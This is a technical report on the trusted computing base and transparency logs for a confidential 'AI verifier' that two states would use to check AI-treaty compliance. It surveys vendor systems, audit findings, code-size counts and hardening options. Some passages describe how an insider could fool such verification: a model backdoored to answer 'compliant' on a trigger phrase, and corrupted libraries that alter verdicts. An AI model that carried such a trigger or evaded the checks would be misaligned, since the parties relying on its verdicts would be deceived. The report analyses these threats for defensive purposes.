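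In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all binaries for these machines as well, and describes an append-only ledger of the hardware. Apple said at the time that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the host software is open source, which lets outsiders read a layer that cloud companies often keep closed. NVIDIA's closed firmware would still prevent a complete rebuild, even if Apple released all its own source.

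Meta's log is simpler. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says in a footnote that the log does not use a Merkle tree. Cloudflare numbers and timestamps each entry and signs its hash, and WhatsApp checks the signature. Anyone can fetch the latest entries from Cloudflare. However, a valid signature doesn't prove that other readers have seen the entry, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to sign hidden entries. The signature would not help Y if both Meta and Cloudflare were in X.

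Meta's transparency log includes an entry for the cache of compiled GPU kernels. A virtual machine loads the cache only after checking this entry, which should stop an operator from substituting a poisoned cache. The log also has entries for the model weights and system prompts, but Meta shows the files themselves only to reviewers under contract.

Even a correct log entry identifies only what its hash covers. Meta hashes the contents of a set of private files in alphabetical order of their names, but leaves out the names themselves. Trail of Bits pointed out that an engineer could rename the files so that the system used one in place of another, without changing the hash. The auditors rated the problem low-severity, and Meta has not fixed it.

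Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google publishes the hashes of its application binaries before the servers handle any traffic. Outside auditors could inspect the source and the binaries. An audit alone does not technically guarantee that the company runs the code the auditors saw, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* notes about an audit of Amazon's Nitro system. Auditors can narrow this gap by comparing the published hashes with the binaries they examined. But the user's device attests only the front-end server. Google checks the machines behind it against internal reference values, and in 2025 it was still planning to let outside experts inspect that evidence.

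Tinfoil publishes the most of the four. Customers can build its machine image themselves and compare the result with the log, if the image is as reproducible as Tinfoil claims.

The auditors confirmed that Meta's system is not fully reproducible. Meta responded to their report with automated builds and provenance checks, and said it was working towards greater reproducibility. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) acknowledges this progress but says that full reproducibility "remains challenging". Outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's whole system either, because Apple publishes only a fraction of its source. Apple's builds may well be deterministic inside the company, but outsiders have no way to tell.

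### Independent checks of running services

Before WhatsApp's service launched, Trail of Bits found 28 problems in it, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. One of the serious problems was that WhatsApp did not check which log a proof came from. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs with few controls and no monitoring. An engineer could have entered a malicious image in a test log, and users' phones would have accepted it. Meta fixed this by making the software accept proofs only from the right log.

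Another serious problem was that the virtual machine read environment variables from a file after the hardware had measured the machine, so the measurement did not cover them. An insider could have used one to load malicious code while the attestation remained valid. Meta now restricts what the variables may contain.

Smaller services have had more basic faults. *Is private inference real yet?*, a dashboard run by Andrew Miller, requests attestation evidence from several providers every day. In May 2026 it reported that Phala models on the inference service RedPill were running a development version of dstack's operating system. Unlike the production version, this one includes a remote-login program, and a start-up script installed whatever login key the operator supplied. The measurement covered the script, so the attestation was accurate. A log would also have recorded the image's hash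 correctly, but customers who checked only for a matching entry would have sent their prompts to a machine that its operator could log in to.

Venice, which forwards encrypted prompts to other companies' machines, had a similar fault. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, an August 2026 audit by the developer of an encryption tool for Venice, found that the gateway where prompts are decrypted also ran a development image. The gateway compiled its own code at start-up, using a cache that survived restarts, so its attestation did not identify the exact code that ran. It also checked the next machine's attestation but continued if the check failed. The audit still concluded that the attestation gave users much more evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep logs.

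NEAR AI had a better arrangement, according to *Is private inference real yet?*. It records every change to its container configuration on a public blockchain, which serves as the log. One client program rejects a new configuration until somebody has reviewed the change and updated the client. In May, the same program detected that NEAR AI had answered a request for DeepSeek with a Qwen model. Users without such a client had less protection, because NEAR AI's own gateway accepted any up-to-date TDX machine regardless of its configuration.

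Tinfoil also received a favourable verdict, but from a manual audit. In the same snapshot, the dashboard's automatic probes obtained none of the expected evidence from Tinfoil.

### A log for two states

Governments X and Y could keep a log of approved versions of the AI verifier, and it would not have to be public. Public logs need outside witnesses partly because millions of users cannot compare tree heads with one another, but two governments can. A tree head consists of the log's root hash and number of entries, which take about 40 bytes. If X and Y exchange tree heads after every change, they will notice at once if they have been shown different versions of the log (a split view).

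A public log would also have drawbacks. It would reveal how often the two states change their software. Anyone who had stolen a copy of the AI verifier could use the log to confirm that the copy was current, and then search the copy for flaws.

A private log is less useful in a dispute. If Y accuses X of running an unapproved version, other governments will hear two conflicting accounts and have no record to check them against. X and Y could solve this by keeping the entries private and publishing only the signed roots. If each entry includes a long random number, the roots reveal nothing about the contents, but they still prevent either state from changing the history. Y could later show an arbitrator the disputed entry and its inclusion proof without revealing the other entries.

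The obvious witnesses are X and Y, with both signatures required. The formula for split views then gives f = 2, so an operator would have to corrupt both states' witnesses. Either state could block a new entry by refusing to sign, but both want that power under a freeze, since no version may run until both approve it. They could add a neutral government as a third witness. It would not need to see the AI verifier, because witnesses handle only roots and consistency proofs. If relations broke down, it would hold a record that both sides accept.

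Monitoring would be much easier for X and Y than for WhatsApp's users. Meta releases a new base image about once a week, and somebody has to judge each one. Under a freeze, the log should not change, so any entry without both approvals is a violation.

However, a log of releases does not record what a machine has run. X could start an unapproved version at night and restore the approved one before Y next asked for an attestation report, and the log would not change. Y should therefore reject any verdict that does not come with a fresh attestation report matching the agreed reference value. X could still run other software on the machine, but Y would not accept that software's verdicts. Y needs the reference value for this check but does not need the log.

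If the check misses an unapproved version, the log and the stored reports may still reveal it later. Suppose Y finds out in March that January's "compliant" verdict came from software Y never approved. If X had to preserve its training records, Y can run the approved AI verifier on them and get a proper verdict. But X has gained two months, which may have been enough to finish the training run it was hiding. For X, the risk is that an unapproved version leaks its secrets to Y, and discovering the leak later would not undo it.

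WhatsApp's system allows this kind of delay. Trail of Bits audited it against a standard of "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run as long as someone is likely to discover it eventually. But X and Y need to approve each version before it runs, and for them the log is mainly useful as proof of what each approved and when.

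## What the trusted computing base includes and how large it is

Before X and Y approve a version of the AI verifier, somebody has to review its trusted computing base (TCB). "Trusted" here means that X and Y depend on every component in the TCB, whether or not it deserves their confidence.

The term "trusted computing base" (TCB) goes back to a US Department of Defense standard of the 1980s, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, better known as the Orange Book. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), a TCB in this sense includes a formally verifiable security policy and a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to reach protected data. The monitor must resist tampering, be impossible for the programs it controls to bypass, and be small enough to analyze completely.

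The operating system has traditionally served as the trusted computing base because the rest of the software runs on top of it. This arrangement poorly suits an AI verifier on an NVIDIA GPU. The GPU runs its own firmware, which the guest's operating system cannot inspect, and Linux is far too large. Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) write in *Gramine-TDX* that it is impossible to audit or formally verify all of Linux, which has more than 20 million lines of code and 15,000 configuration options.

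More recent definitions don't require a reference monitor. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* defines the TCB as the firmware and software that a system's security depends on. But "security" can mean several things, and a component that matters for one of them may not matter for another.

### The TCB depends on the property

The trusted computing base for a property P, written TCB(P), is the set of components that could break P if they were faulty or malicious. An AI verifier needs at least three properties: it must not leak either state's secrets, must run the agreed model and code, and must compute its verdict correctly from the records. Anyone who wants all three has to trust every component in the union of their TCBs.

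The table assumes that the TEE works and that the inference engine runs inside the guest, in a sandbox that lets out only the verdict.

| Component | Can it leak secrets? | Can it replace the agreed model or code? | Can it falsify the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor on the host | Only what it can infer from timing and traffic | No | No |
| Guest operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA's kernel modules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
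| Matrix libraries such as cuBLAS | Only through the verdict and its timing | Yes, within the sandbox | Yes |
| Inference engine | Only through the verdict and its timing | Yes, within the sandbox | Yes |

The hypervisor is the host program that creates and runs virtual machines. Kleen and Reshetova explain in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* that the main purpose of TDX is to remove the guest's need to trust the hypervisor. But the host still creates and destroys the guest and manages its access to the machine's resources, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*. Gu and colleagues likewise note that neither the processor's protection nor the GPU's covers availability.

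X's administrators can therefore stop the AI verifier at any moment, including just before it would have returned "non-compliant". If X and Y added a fourth property, such as a verdict within a day, the TCB would again include the hypervisor, as well as the data centre's power supply. The states would do better to agree in advance that a missing verdict triggers an investigation.

Keeping the hypervisor outside the TCB also requires the guest to handle the hypervisor's messages safely. In an attack called Heckler, the host sends the guest an old type of software interrupt. Linux treated it as a request from one of its own programs and carried it out, which could give the attacker complete control of the confidential virtual machine. Linux developers have fixed this flaw, but Kuvaiskii and colleagues expect similar attacks because Heckler used only one of hundreds of places where the kernel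 accepts input from the host.

The guest operating system can break all three properties because it controls the memory of every program in the guest. It could copy the training records, replace the inference engine after recording its hash, or change the verdict before it leaves the guest. NVIDIA's kernel modules run with the same privileges. Taking over the guest would also defeat the GPU's own protection. As Gu and colleagues point out, the guest holds all the sensitive data before sending it to the GPU and fully controls the GPU's configuration.

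A matrix library normally runs in the same process as the inference engine, so a sandbox has to contain both. A corrupt cuBLAS could detect a pattern in its input and change a few products, turning "non-compliant" into "compliant" while every register still held the agreed hash. It would have trouble leaking secrets, though, because a verdict with two possible values carries at most one bit. A thousand verdicts could carry at most a thousand bits of a secret, apart from whatever their timing reveals.

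The sandbox therefore helps X, whose main fear is a leak, more than Y, who still depends on every component that touches the computation.

Excluding a component from the TCB also adds a new one, the boundary around the excluded component. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* treats this boundary as sensitive. If nobody can review the boundary, everything behind it counts as sensitive too. X can therefore leave the inference engine out of its secrecy TCB only after reviewing the sandbox.

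Published TCB sizes need the same care, since they often refer to a narrower property than the reader has in mind. *Asterinas* (2025) describes an operating system written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Only 14.0% of the system counts as TCB, because the compiler keeps the rest from corrupting memory. The rest can still contain logic errors and return a wrong answer, so Y could not ignore the other 86% of such a system when checking that verdicts are correct.

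### Current sizes

The choice of counting tool alone can shift the measured size of Linux by millions of lines. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four counting programs on the same copy of Linux on 30 June 2026. The simplest counts every line of every file and gave 43.2 million. Two that recognise programming languages found about 32.4 million lines of code, the rest being comments, blank lines and other files. The fourth, cloc, found only 30.5 million because by default it skips the files that describe the hardware of particular devices.

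Any one Linux kernel is built from only part of the Linux source code. Kuvaiskii and colleagues counted the lines compiled into several kernels, including one they configured for TDX and one for Firecracker, Amazon's system for small virtual machines. Yamada (2025), in *tinyconfig*, gives a lower limit, the size of the smallest standard configuration on an Arm processor, but such a kernel lacks most of what an AI verifier would need.

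Debian counts the source lines in the packages it distributes, excluding comments and blank lines. "No count known" in the table means that nobody seems to have published a count.

| Component | Size | Version | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, all source code | 32.4 million lines | 7.2-rc1, June 2026 | Code in all languages | sk |
| Linux, C code only | 26.6 million lines | 6.16.9, 2025 | C code for all hardware | Debian |
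| Linux for a TDX guest | 2.05 million lines | 5.19, counted in 2024 | Lines compiled into the kernel | Kuvaiskii and colleagues |
| Linux for Firecracker | 1.07 million lines | 6.1, counted in 2024 | Lines compiled into the kernel | Kuvaiskii and colleagues |
| Linux, smallest configuration | 564,192 bytes | June 2025 | Kernel binary for Arm | Yamada |
| NVIDIA's open kernel modules | 1.17 million lines | 550.163.01, 2025 | Code in all languages | Debian |
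| PyTorch | 2.51 million lines | 2.9.1, 2025 | 59% Python, 38% C++ | Debian |
| vLLM and its dependencies | More than PyTorch alone | No count known | PyTorch is one of the dependencies | None |
| GSP firmware (closed) | 37.2 million bytes | 550.163.01, 2025 | Compressed package | Debian |
| CUDA driver, cuBLAS and cuDNN (mostly closed) | No count known | None | Outsiders can measure only the binaries | None |

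The TDX kernel, NVIDIA's modules and PyTorch add up to about 5.7 million lines of code. This sum is rough because the counts use different methods. It includes PyTorch's tests, which the AI verifier wouldn't run, and it may omit some of PyTorch's GPU code, since Debian's list of languages has no entry for CUDA. It also excludes vLLM, the Python interpreter, the other packages and all the closed code. X and Y would probably depend on at least several million lines unless they removed a great deal of code.

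Some parts are easy to leave out. Two of NVIDIA's five kernel modules deal with displays, and a machine in a data centre can probably do without them. The largest driver in Linux, for AMD's GPUs, has about 6.35 million lines by sk's count, but a guest with an NVIDIA GPU never needs to compile it.

GPU drivers have grown quickly. In *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, Wu, Tian and Kim (2023) put AMD's driver at 1.79 million lines in Linux 5.9, a version from 2020. They put nouveau, a driver for NVIDIA's GPUs that volunteers developed largely without the company's help, at 209,000 lines. Both figures are now out of date. Nouveau's would especially mislead an AI verifier, since NVIDIA's own open modules are more than five times as large.

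### What a line count leaves out

Comparisons often count all of one program's source but only the part of another program that runs. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026), a paper on isolating parts of a program on Arm processors, compares Arm's reference firmware, at 590,000 lines, with Linux, at 26 million. By that count, Linux is 44 times as large. If a TDX kernel of about 2 million lines is any guide, the part of Linux that runs is only three or four times as large as the firmware's full source. No single machine is likely to use all of the firmware's source either.

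Even a finished kernel includes code that never runs. When Yamada turned on an option that removes functions and data that nothing refers to, the smallest Arm kernel shrank by about a quarter, from 754,360 bytes to 564,192. *Asterinas* leaves out such code by counting only the source lines that still have a counterpart in the compiler's output after this kind of stripping.

That measure has no obvious equivalent for the 1.47 million lines of Python in PyTorch, because Python resolves imports while the program runs. Dead code can also be a security risk. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who has found a memory error strings together fragments of code already in the program, which can come from functions the program would never call.

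Generated code also distorts the line count. According to sk, register definition files, mostly generated from hardware descriptions, made up about a third of one large addition to AMD's driver. A reviewer can check the generator and skim its output, so a million such lines take far less work to review than a million handwritten ones. For GPU kernels, the line count can instead understate the amount of code, since a short template may expand into a great deal of machine code.

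A line count barely reflects configuration, which determines how much of the code an attacker can reach. Kuvaiskii and colleagues also used an automatic analyser to count the places where each kernel reads data that the untrusted host controls.

| Kernel | Lines compiled in | Places that read data from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04, general purpose | 2,048,000 | 15,628 |
| Linux for TDX | 2,046,000 | 1,098 |
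| Linux for Firecracker | 1,067,000 | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | 57,000 | 177 |

Patching and configuring Linux for TDX removed only 0.1% of the code but 93% of the places where the kernel takes input from the host. The Firecracker kernel has half the code but only 17% fewer of these inputs. If X's host is the attacker, X and Y learn more from the number of inputs than from the number of lines. The analyser misses some inputs and reports others wrongly, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Gramine-TDX, a small kernel written for single-purpose guests, has by far the fewest inputs, but in its current form it could not run the AI verifier because it gives programs no access to a GPU.

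Researchers usually leave the compiler out as well. *MicroHasTEE* (2026), which describes a system for small Arm chips, acknowledges that its security depends on the compiler, the C library, the linker and the assembler, but omits them from the count "for the sake of presentation". *Asterinas* likewise assumes the Rust tools are trustworthy. *safeL4* (2026) describes an operating system of 22,018 lines and warns that neither its source count nor its linked count fully represents the TCB. In Rust-based systems like this one, the language's core libraries make up much of the trusted code.

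A low number may also cover only the code a project has added. *CCX* (2026), a system for running programs written for Intel's SGX on Arm processors, adds 4,462 lines to firmware that already has about 593,000. The increase is under 1% and is the smallest among comparable systems, but according to the paper, comparing whole TCBs gives a different result. The 4,462 lines also exclude a cryptographic library that CCX uses, because the firmware already contained it.

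Closed firmware is the most serious omission for X and Y. Wu and colleagues report a TCB of about 3,800 lines for their GPU design, which keeps the driver outside the TCB. That count excludes the GPU's firmware, the machine's start-up firmware and the processor's microcode, all of which they assume are trustworthy. In their comparison of rival designs, the entry for two systems is "firmware", with no number.

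The 1.17 million lines in NVIDIA's open kernel modules likewise cover only part of what people normally think of as the driver. The modules send requests to the GSP, the GPU's managing processor, whose closed firmware carries them out. That firmware is in a package of 37 million bytes. Nobody can reliably convert that size into lines of source, because some of the package may be data and Debian's figure is for a compressed file.

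### Evidence that size matters

Kuvaiskii and colleagues write that the size of a TCB closely correlates with its potential vulnerabilities, though they cite earlier work for this and do not test it. A common way to study the question is to divide the defects that people have found in a program by its number of lines. The resulting defect density gives a simple model. If exploitable flaws occur independently at a rate of r per line, a program of N lines contains rN of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is

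P(no flaw) = e^(−rN).

Suppose that one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines survives all testing and review. This rate is invented for illustration.

| Lines | Expected flaws | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 2,046,000 | 20.5 | About 1 in 770 million |
| 1,067,000 | 10.7 | About 1 in 43,000 |
| 57,000 | 0.57 | 57% |

In this model, removing a million lines from the TDX kernel would do little for X and Y, because an attacker needs only one flaw and about ten would remain. Removing code starts to help when the expected number of flaws approaches one.

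Flaws cluster in complicated or neglected code. Researchers disagree about what counts as a line or a defect, and a measured density includes only the defects that somebody has found, many of which no attacker could use. An average also doesn't describe a flaw that an opponent has planted on purpose. X's agents would put it wherever reviewers were least likely to look, and hiding it is easier in a large program but possible in a small one.

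Recent figures for Linux show how much the number of known vulnerabilities depends on how hard people search for them. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, reposted on a FreeBSD forum, reports numbers from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux. From version 6.9 to 6.19, each release fixed about 500 CVEs. Since 7.0 the figure has been above 1,000, and in 7.2 it passed 1,500.

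Linux grew by only about 1.3% between 7.1 and the first test version of 7.2, so this growth cannot explain the jump. The report suggests that generative AI is helping people find more flaws. Most of the flaws are probably old, so older kernels contained far more vulnerabilities than anyone had recorded. A rival state could run the same tools on a version that X and Y had frozen. The report adds that many of the flaws are minor and are in old or obscure drivers, which the AI verifier's kernel should leave out anyway.

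In October 2026, Debian listed 90 open security issues for NVIDIA's driver in its development distribution. That is a lot for a component that can break all three properties, even though the count overstates the danger in some ways. An open issue means that Debian has not yet shipped a fix, but NVIDIA may already have one in a newer release. The first issue listed concerns the installation program, which X and Y would not run inside the finished guest.

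Less is known about the matrix libraries, partly because the tools for finding flaws in GPU code are new. *CuFuzz* (2026) reports that CUDA code is prone to the same memory errors as C and C++, and that attackers can exploit them on a GPU. One published attack, Mind Control, uses such errors to undermine a neural network. Programmers have long looked for these errors in ordinary software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. *CuFuzz* describes GPU fuzzing as "in its infancy" and translates GPU code so that established tools can test it on an ordinary processor.

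Translation requires source code, so it doesn't work for cuBLAS. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) presents a different tool with almost the same name. It runs the original binaries on a real GPU, so it can test closed libraries too. X and Y could use it on the exact files they plan to freeze. A clean result would be mildly reassuring about accidental errors, but it would show little about a hidden function that reacts only to one particular input, since a fuzzer would almost certainly never try that input.

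Inference engines have had serious flaws as well. In November 2025 the vLLM project disclosed CVE-2025-62164, which affected a feature that lets users send the model numbers instead of text. vLLM passed these numbers to PyTorch without checking them properly, and a recent version of PyTorch had disabled one of its own checks by default. A crafted input could then write outside its area of memory, crash the engine and possibly run the attacker's code. An AI verifier that accepts only text could leave the feature out, but a reviewer who reads each program separately may still miss other flaws that depend on how two programs interact.

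The smallest components are not necessarily the safest. *Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis et al., 2025) traces 54% of the published CVEs related to AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX to the underlying firmware, which is tiny next to the millions of lines in a guest's operating system. That share must partly reflect how the CVEs were selected, since an ordinary Linux flaw would not count as a problem with SEV-SNP or TDX even if it exposed everything in the guest. Even so, a single flaw in the firmware can undo the isolation of every guest on the machine.

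### The model's weights

The weights also belong in the TCB. BlindLlama's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, the documentation of a private AI service, lists them with the application code, because anyone who can alter a model's weights may be able to change its output. A hash can rule out later alterations. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 billion bytes, but its SHA-384 digest is only 48 bytes long.

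The weights cannot be reviewed the way code can, because they have no source text. Even with the training data and the training program, X and Y could learn only how the weights were produced, not how the model will judge a particular record. Researchers have methods for studying the inside of a neural network, but none gives the kind of assurance that reading a short program does.

The AI verifier could therefore leak nothing, run exactly the agreed model and carry out every multiplication correctly, and still wrongly answer "compliant" because somebody had trained the model to give that answer whenever a certain phrase appears. Testing is unlikely to reveal this. If the phrase is six words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 1.6 × 10^28 possibilities, and a machine trying a million per second would need roughly 500 trillion years to try them all.

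## Ways to make the trusted computing base smaller

Designers can shrink the TCB by deleting code or by confining it so that it cannot break a given property. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) argues for confinement. Nobody can comprehensively verify mass-market software, so designers should make the part that a property depends on small enough to verify and keep the rest from affecting that property.

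Deleting code helps both states because deleted code cannot break any of the AI verifier's three properties. Confining code, as the sandbox around the inference engine does, mainly helps X.

### A smaller operating system and hypervisor

The guest's operating system can break all three properties, so it is a natural starting point. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a secure operating system and hypervisor are more feasible than the size and security record of Linux suggest. An operating system that only checks compliance with rules on AI could omit many drivers, the graphical interface and most of the code for sharing resources among programs. It might then be small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification.

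Gramine-TDX, a 57,000-line kernel by Kuvaiskii and colleagues, supports the case for a smaller trusted computing base, but it lacks GPU access. NVIDIA's open kernel modules are about 20 times as large as Gramine-TDX and are written to run inside Linux. X and Y would have to either adapt the modules to a small kernel and maintain the adapted version, or keep a trimmed Linux.

The argument about hypervisors is weaker because most of the code that could break the isolation of its example, KVM, is outside KVM's own files. Baker and colleagues write that some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. They cite a security expert who was confident that such a hypervisor, "like KVM", would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. But KVM is part of the Linux kernel and relies on Linux to manage memory and schedule the processor. *seL4 Microkernel for virtualization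 use-cases* (2022) describes the result as a "huge TCB". KVM also needs a separate program, such as QEMU, to create virtual machines.

The claim is better supported for other hypervisors. *seL4 Microkernel for virtualization use-cases* also describes a design based on KVM whose most privileged part is small enough to verify formally. The design works on only one processor architecture, and its developers may struggle to keep their changes working with new versions of Linux.

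For X and Y, the guest matters more than the hypervisor because TDX keeps the host's hypervisor out of the TCB for all three properties. A small, reviewed hypervisor would provide a second barrier if TDX had a flaw. It would matter most on a machine that both states guard but that has no TEE.

A small operating system would probably reduce speed only slightly, but it would require a lot of skilled labour. According to Baker and colleagues, secure operating systems have received little funding, partly because companies face low penalties for weak security. They expect that interest in protecting model weights from theft could attract more funding.

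### Confining the inference engine

Edgeless Systems' AI service uses third-party inference engines such as vLLM, which change often. The company considers it "impractical" to review each version and include it in attestation, so it confines the engine to a sandbox inside a confidential virtual machine. The sandbox is based on gVisor, a program that itself handles the requests an application makes to the operating system. The engine can communicate only with the GPU and with a proxy that encrypts everything leaving the sandbox.

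Sandboxing the engine with gVisor and a proxy removes the engine and its libraries, including PyTorch's 2.5 million lines, from the TCB for secrecy, but adds gVisor and the proxy. The engine needs no changes. The slowdown is probably modest, since an engine spends much of its time waiting for the GPU. Hugenroth and colleagues found that a hardened sandbox made software builds 62% slower, but builds make requests to the operating system almost constantly.

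That trade-off may be good for a customer who fears only that a chat service will leak prompts. It would be bad for Y if attestation did not cover the engine, because X could then install an engine that always outputs "compliant". X and Y should use the sandbox but still review and measure the engine.

The sandbox must let the engine send work to the GPU through NVIDIA's kernel modules, which run with full privileges in the guest. A corrupted engine could escape the sandbox by sending a malformed request that exploits a flaw in these modules. The modules therefore stay in the TCB even for secrecy.

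### Checking GPU programs before they run

Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, designed a system to take the GPU driver out of the TCB as well. It inspects each GPU kernel when a program loads it:

1. A validator disassembles the kernel's machine code. Because it works on the finished binary, nobody has to trust the compiler.
2. For each instruction that reads or writes memory, the validator derives a formula for the address.
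3. The developer supplies preconditions, which are limits on the values that a program may pass to the kernel. The validator proves that, within these limits, every address falls in a region the kernel may use.
4. At each launch, a security monitor compares the actual values with the preconditions and starts the kernel only if they fit.

Take a kernel that fills an array, with 128 groups of 256 threads. Thread t writes four bytes starting at the address base + 4t. The threads are numbered from 0 to 32,767, so the last byte written is at base + 131,071. If the permitted region ends just before address E, one precondition is enough:

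base + 131,072 ≤ E.

A single comparison at launch then covers all 32,768 writes. The method works well for matrix multiplication, where the addresses follow a regular pattern. It fails when the address depends on a number stored in memory, as in a[b[i]], so the developer has to add a check that runs with the kernel.

Two monitors enforce the results. One runs inside the application's confidential virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the guest's Linux. The other is a small hypervisor beneath the separate virtual machine that runs the GPU driver. The driver still does its usual work, but the hypervisor checks its requests to the GPU and stops it from, for example, giving two applications access to the same private memory. AMD had not published a specification for starting the GPU, so the researchers recorded a normal start-up and studied the driver's source code. In the process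 they found five security bugs in the driver, which its developers confirmed and fixed.

Mai and colleagues put their TCB at 82,738 lines of code, although the components they list add up to 82,378. Rust's runtime library makes up more than 60% of it. They compare it with a conventional system of Linux and AMD's driver, which has 1.5 million lines, about 18 times as many. AMD's ROCm software, which programs use to reach the GPU, would add 397,000 lines to the conventional system.

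The tests used an AMD RX6900XT, a consumer graphics card.

| Test | Conventional system | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, 23 applications | 1 | 0.89 to 1.27 |
| Inference with BERT, a language model | 1 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Launching an empty kernel | 13 µs | 25 µs |
| Peak transfer rate between main memory and GPU | 10.6 GB/s | 2.2 GB/s |

BERT needed no additional run-time checks. Fine-tuning GPT-2 needed 44, along with 1,529 preconditions, though a script could write many of these. Both models are small, with 110 million and 124 million weights. Slow launches should affect a large model less, because each kernel does more work. Loading 140 billion bytes of weights at 2.2 GB/s would take about a minute, which X and Y could easily accept.

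The main weakness for Y is that the validator proves where a kernel writes but not whether the numbers it writes are right. A corrupt matrix kernel that writes a wrong product to the correct place would pass. Honeycomb therefore protects secrets and isolates programs, but it doesn't protect the verdict from a bad kernel.

The secrecy claim also needs some caution, because the application still runs on Linux inside its virtual machine, and an ordinary kernel can read the memory of the programs it runs. The researchers had not yet turned on AMD's memory protection for the driver's virtual machine. They trust the GPU's firmware, which the card accepts if it carries a valid signature. Their design also relies on SEV-TIO, AMD's protection for traffic between processor and devices. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), an effort to verify AMD's technology, does not cover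 SEV-TIO.

Wu and colleagues also keep the driver outside the TCB. They used automated tools to verify the specification and code of their small hypervisor for an NVIDIA GPU. The hypervisor slowed deep learning by 13.1% on average and general GPU benchmarks by 18%. To save time, it doesn't encrypt data on the way to the GPU and relies on the processor's page tables to block other software's access. The researchers exclude physical attacks, but X's staff could attach a probe to the connection between processor and GPU, so X could probably defeat this design in its own data centre.

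### Replacing the inference engine with a small one

Inference takes little code. *llama2.c* runs models of the Llama 2 design from one C file of roughly 970 lines, or about 700 by the project's own description. It uses no CUDA or outside libraries and can be built with just the GCC compiler. Another version supports weights stored in one byte each.

vLLM, a production engine, supports many model designs, combines requests from many users, splits a model across several GPUs and reuses earlier computations. X and Y need only one model and have few users, so much of this would be unnecessary for them.

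An inference engine can be short without being slow. According to daily.dev, nano-vLLM reimplements the core of vLLM in about 1,200 lines of Python. In the project's benchmark, it produced 1,434 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 1,361 for vLLM. That test used a consumer GPU and a model of only 0.6 billion weights. LMSYS (2025), which develops another engine, reports that its compact version of that engine consistently beat nano-vLLM on an H200, with models of up to 14 billion weights. But nano-vLLM still depends on PyTorch and CUDA, so it shrinks only the top layer of the stack.

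*llm.c* trains language models in plain C and CUDA, without "245MB of PyTorch or 107MB of cPython", the standard Python interpreter. In 2024 it trained GPT-2, its main task, about 7% faster than the development version of PyTorch at the time. *calm* applies a similar approach to inference on a single GPU. Its documentation says that it is not meant to be production-ready, and refers people who want to process several requests together to vLLM. The AI verifier could process records one at a time, but doing so would leave much of the GPU's capacity unused.

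Removing PyTorch helps X and Y with all three properties, but a few specialists must then write and test GPU kernels for the chosen model, and repeat some of that work if the states change the model. A small engine also has fewer users who might notice an error.

### Driving a GPU with open software

A small engine still needs a kernel driver, a library that submits work to the GPU, a compiler for the GPU's machine code, and the GPU's firmware. AMD publishes the source for all of these except the firmware. Mai and colleagues report 608,000 lines of driver code for their one card, 397,000 for ROCm and about two million for the compiler tools. X and Y could read all of the published code, but it is about three million lines long.

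Part of the trusted computing base could shrink. Mai and colleagues wrote their own library of about 8,500 lines for submitting work to the GPU and used it for all their benchmarks. It was generally faster than AMD's, except for large memory copies. They still took many kernels from AMD's libraries or had PyTorch generate them.

NVIDIA's open kernel modules supply only the kernel-mode driver. The volunteers who develop Mesa, Linux's open graphics software, have written a compiler that produces NVIDIA machine code, so that step does not require closed tools. Confidential mode is harder to support, because an open replacement for CUDA's user-mode driver would have to reproduce the closed encryption protocol that Gu and colleagues could not examine. Nobody seems to have done so. Even with such a replacement, NVIDIA's signed firmware would remain in the trusted computing base.

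X and Y could avoid all of this by not using a GPU. *llama2.c* runs on an ordinary processor, so it could run in a TDX guest with no NVIDIA code. They could compile it with GCC, which people have bootstrapped from a tiny seed and checked with Wheeler's test.

The cost is speed. To produce one token, a simple engine reads every weight from memory once. Suppose the model has 70 billion one-byte weights and the server's memory delivers 500 billion bytes per second, an assumed figure. Each token then takes at least

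70 billion ÷ 500 billion = 0.14 seconds,

so the engine handles at most about seven tokens per second. A million tokens of training records would take at least 39 hours. The engine could read its input faster by processing many tokens for each pass over the weights, but that takes more code. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and these would also run faster.

### Formal verification

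The best-known verified operating system kernel is seL4, a microkernel. It keeps programs apart and passes messages between them, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. "seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel" (2009) reports a proof that about 8,700 lines of C are correct. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools and methods.

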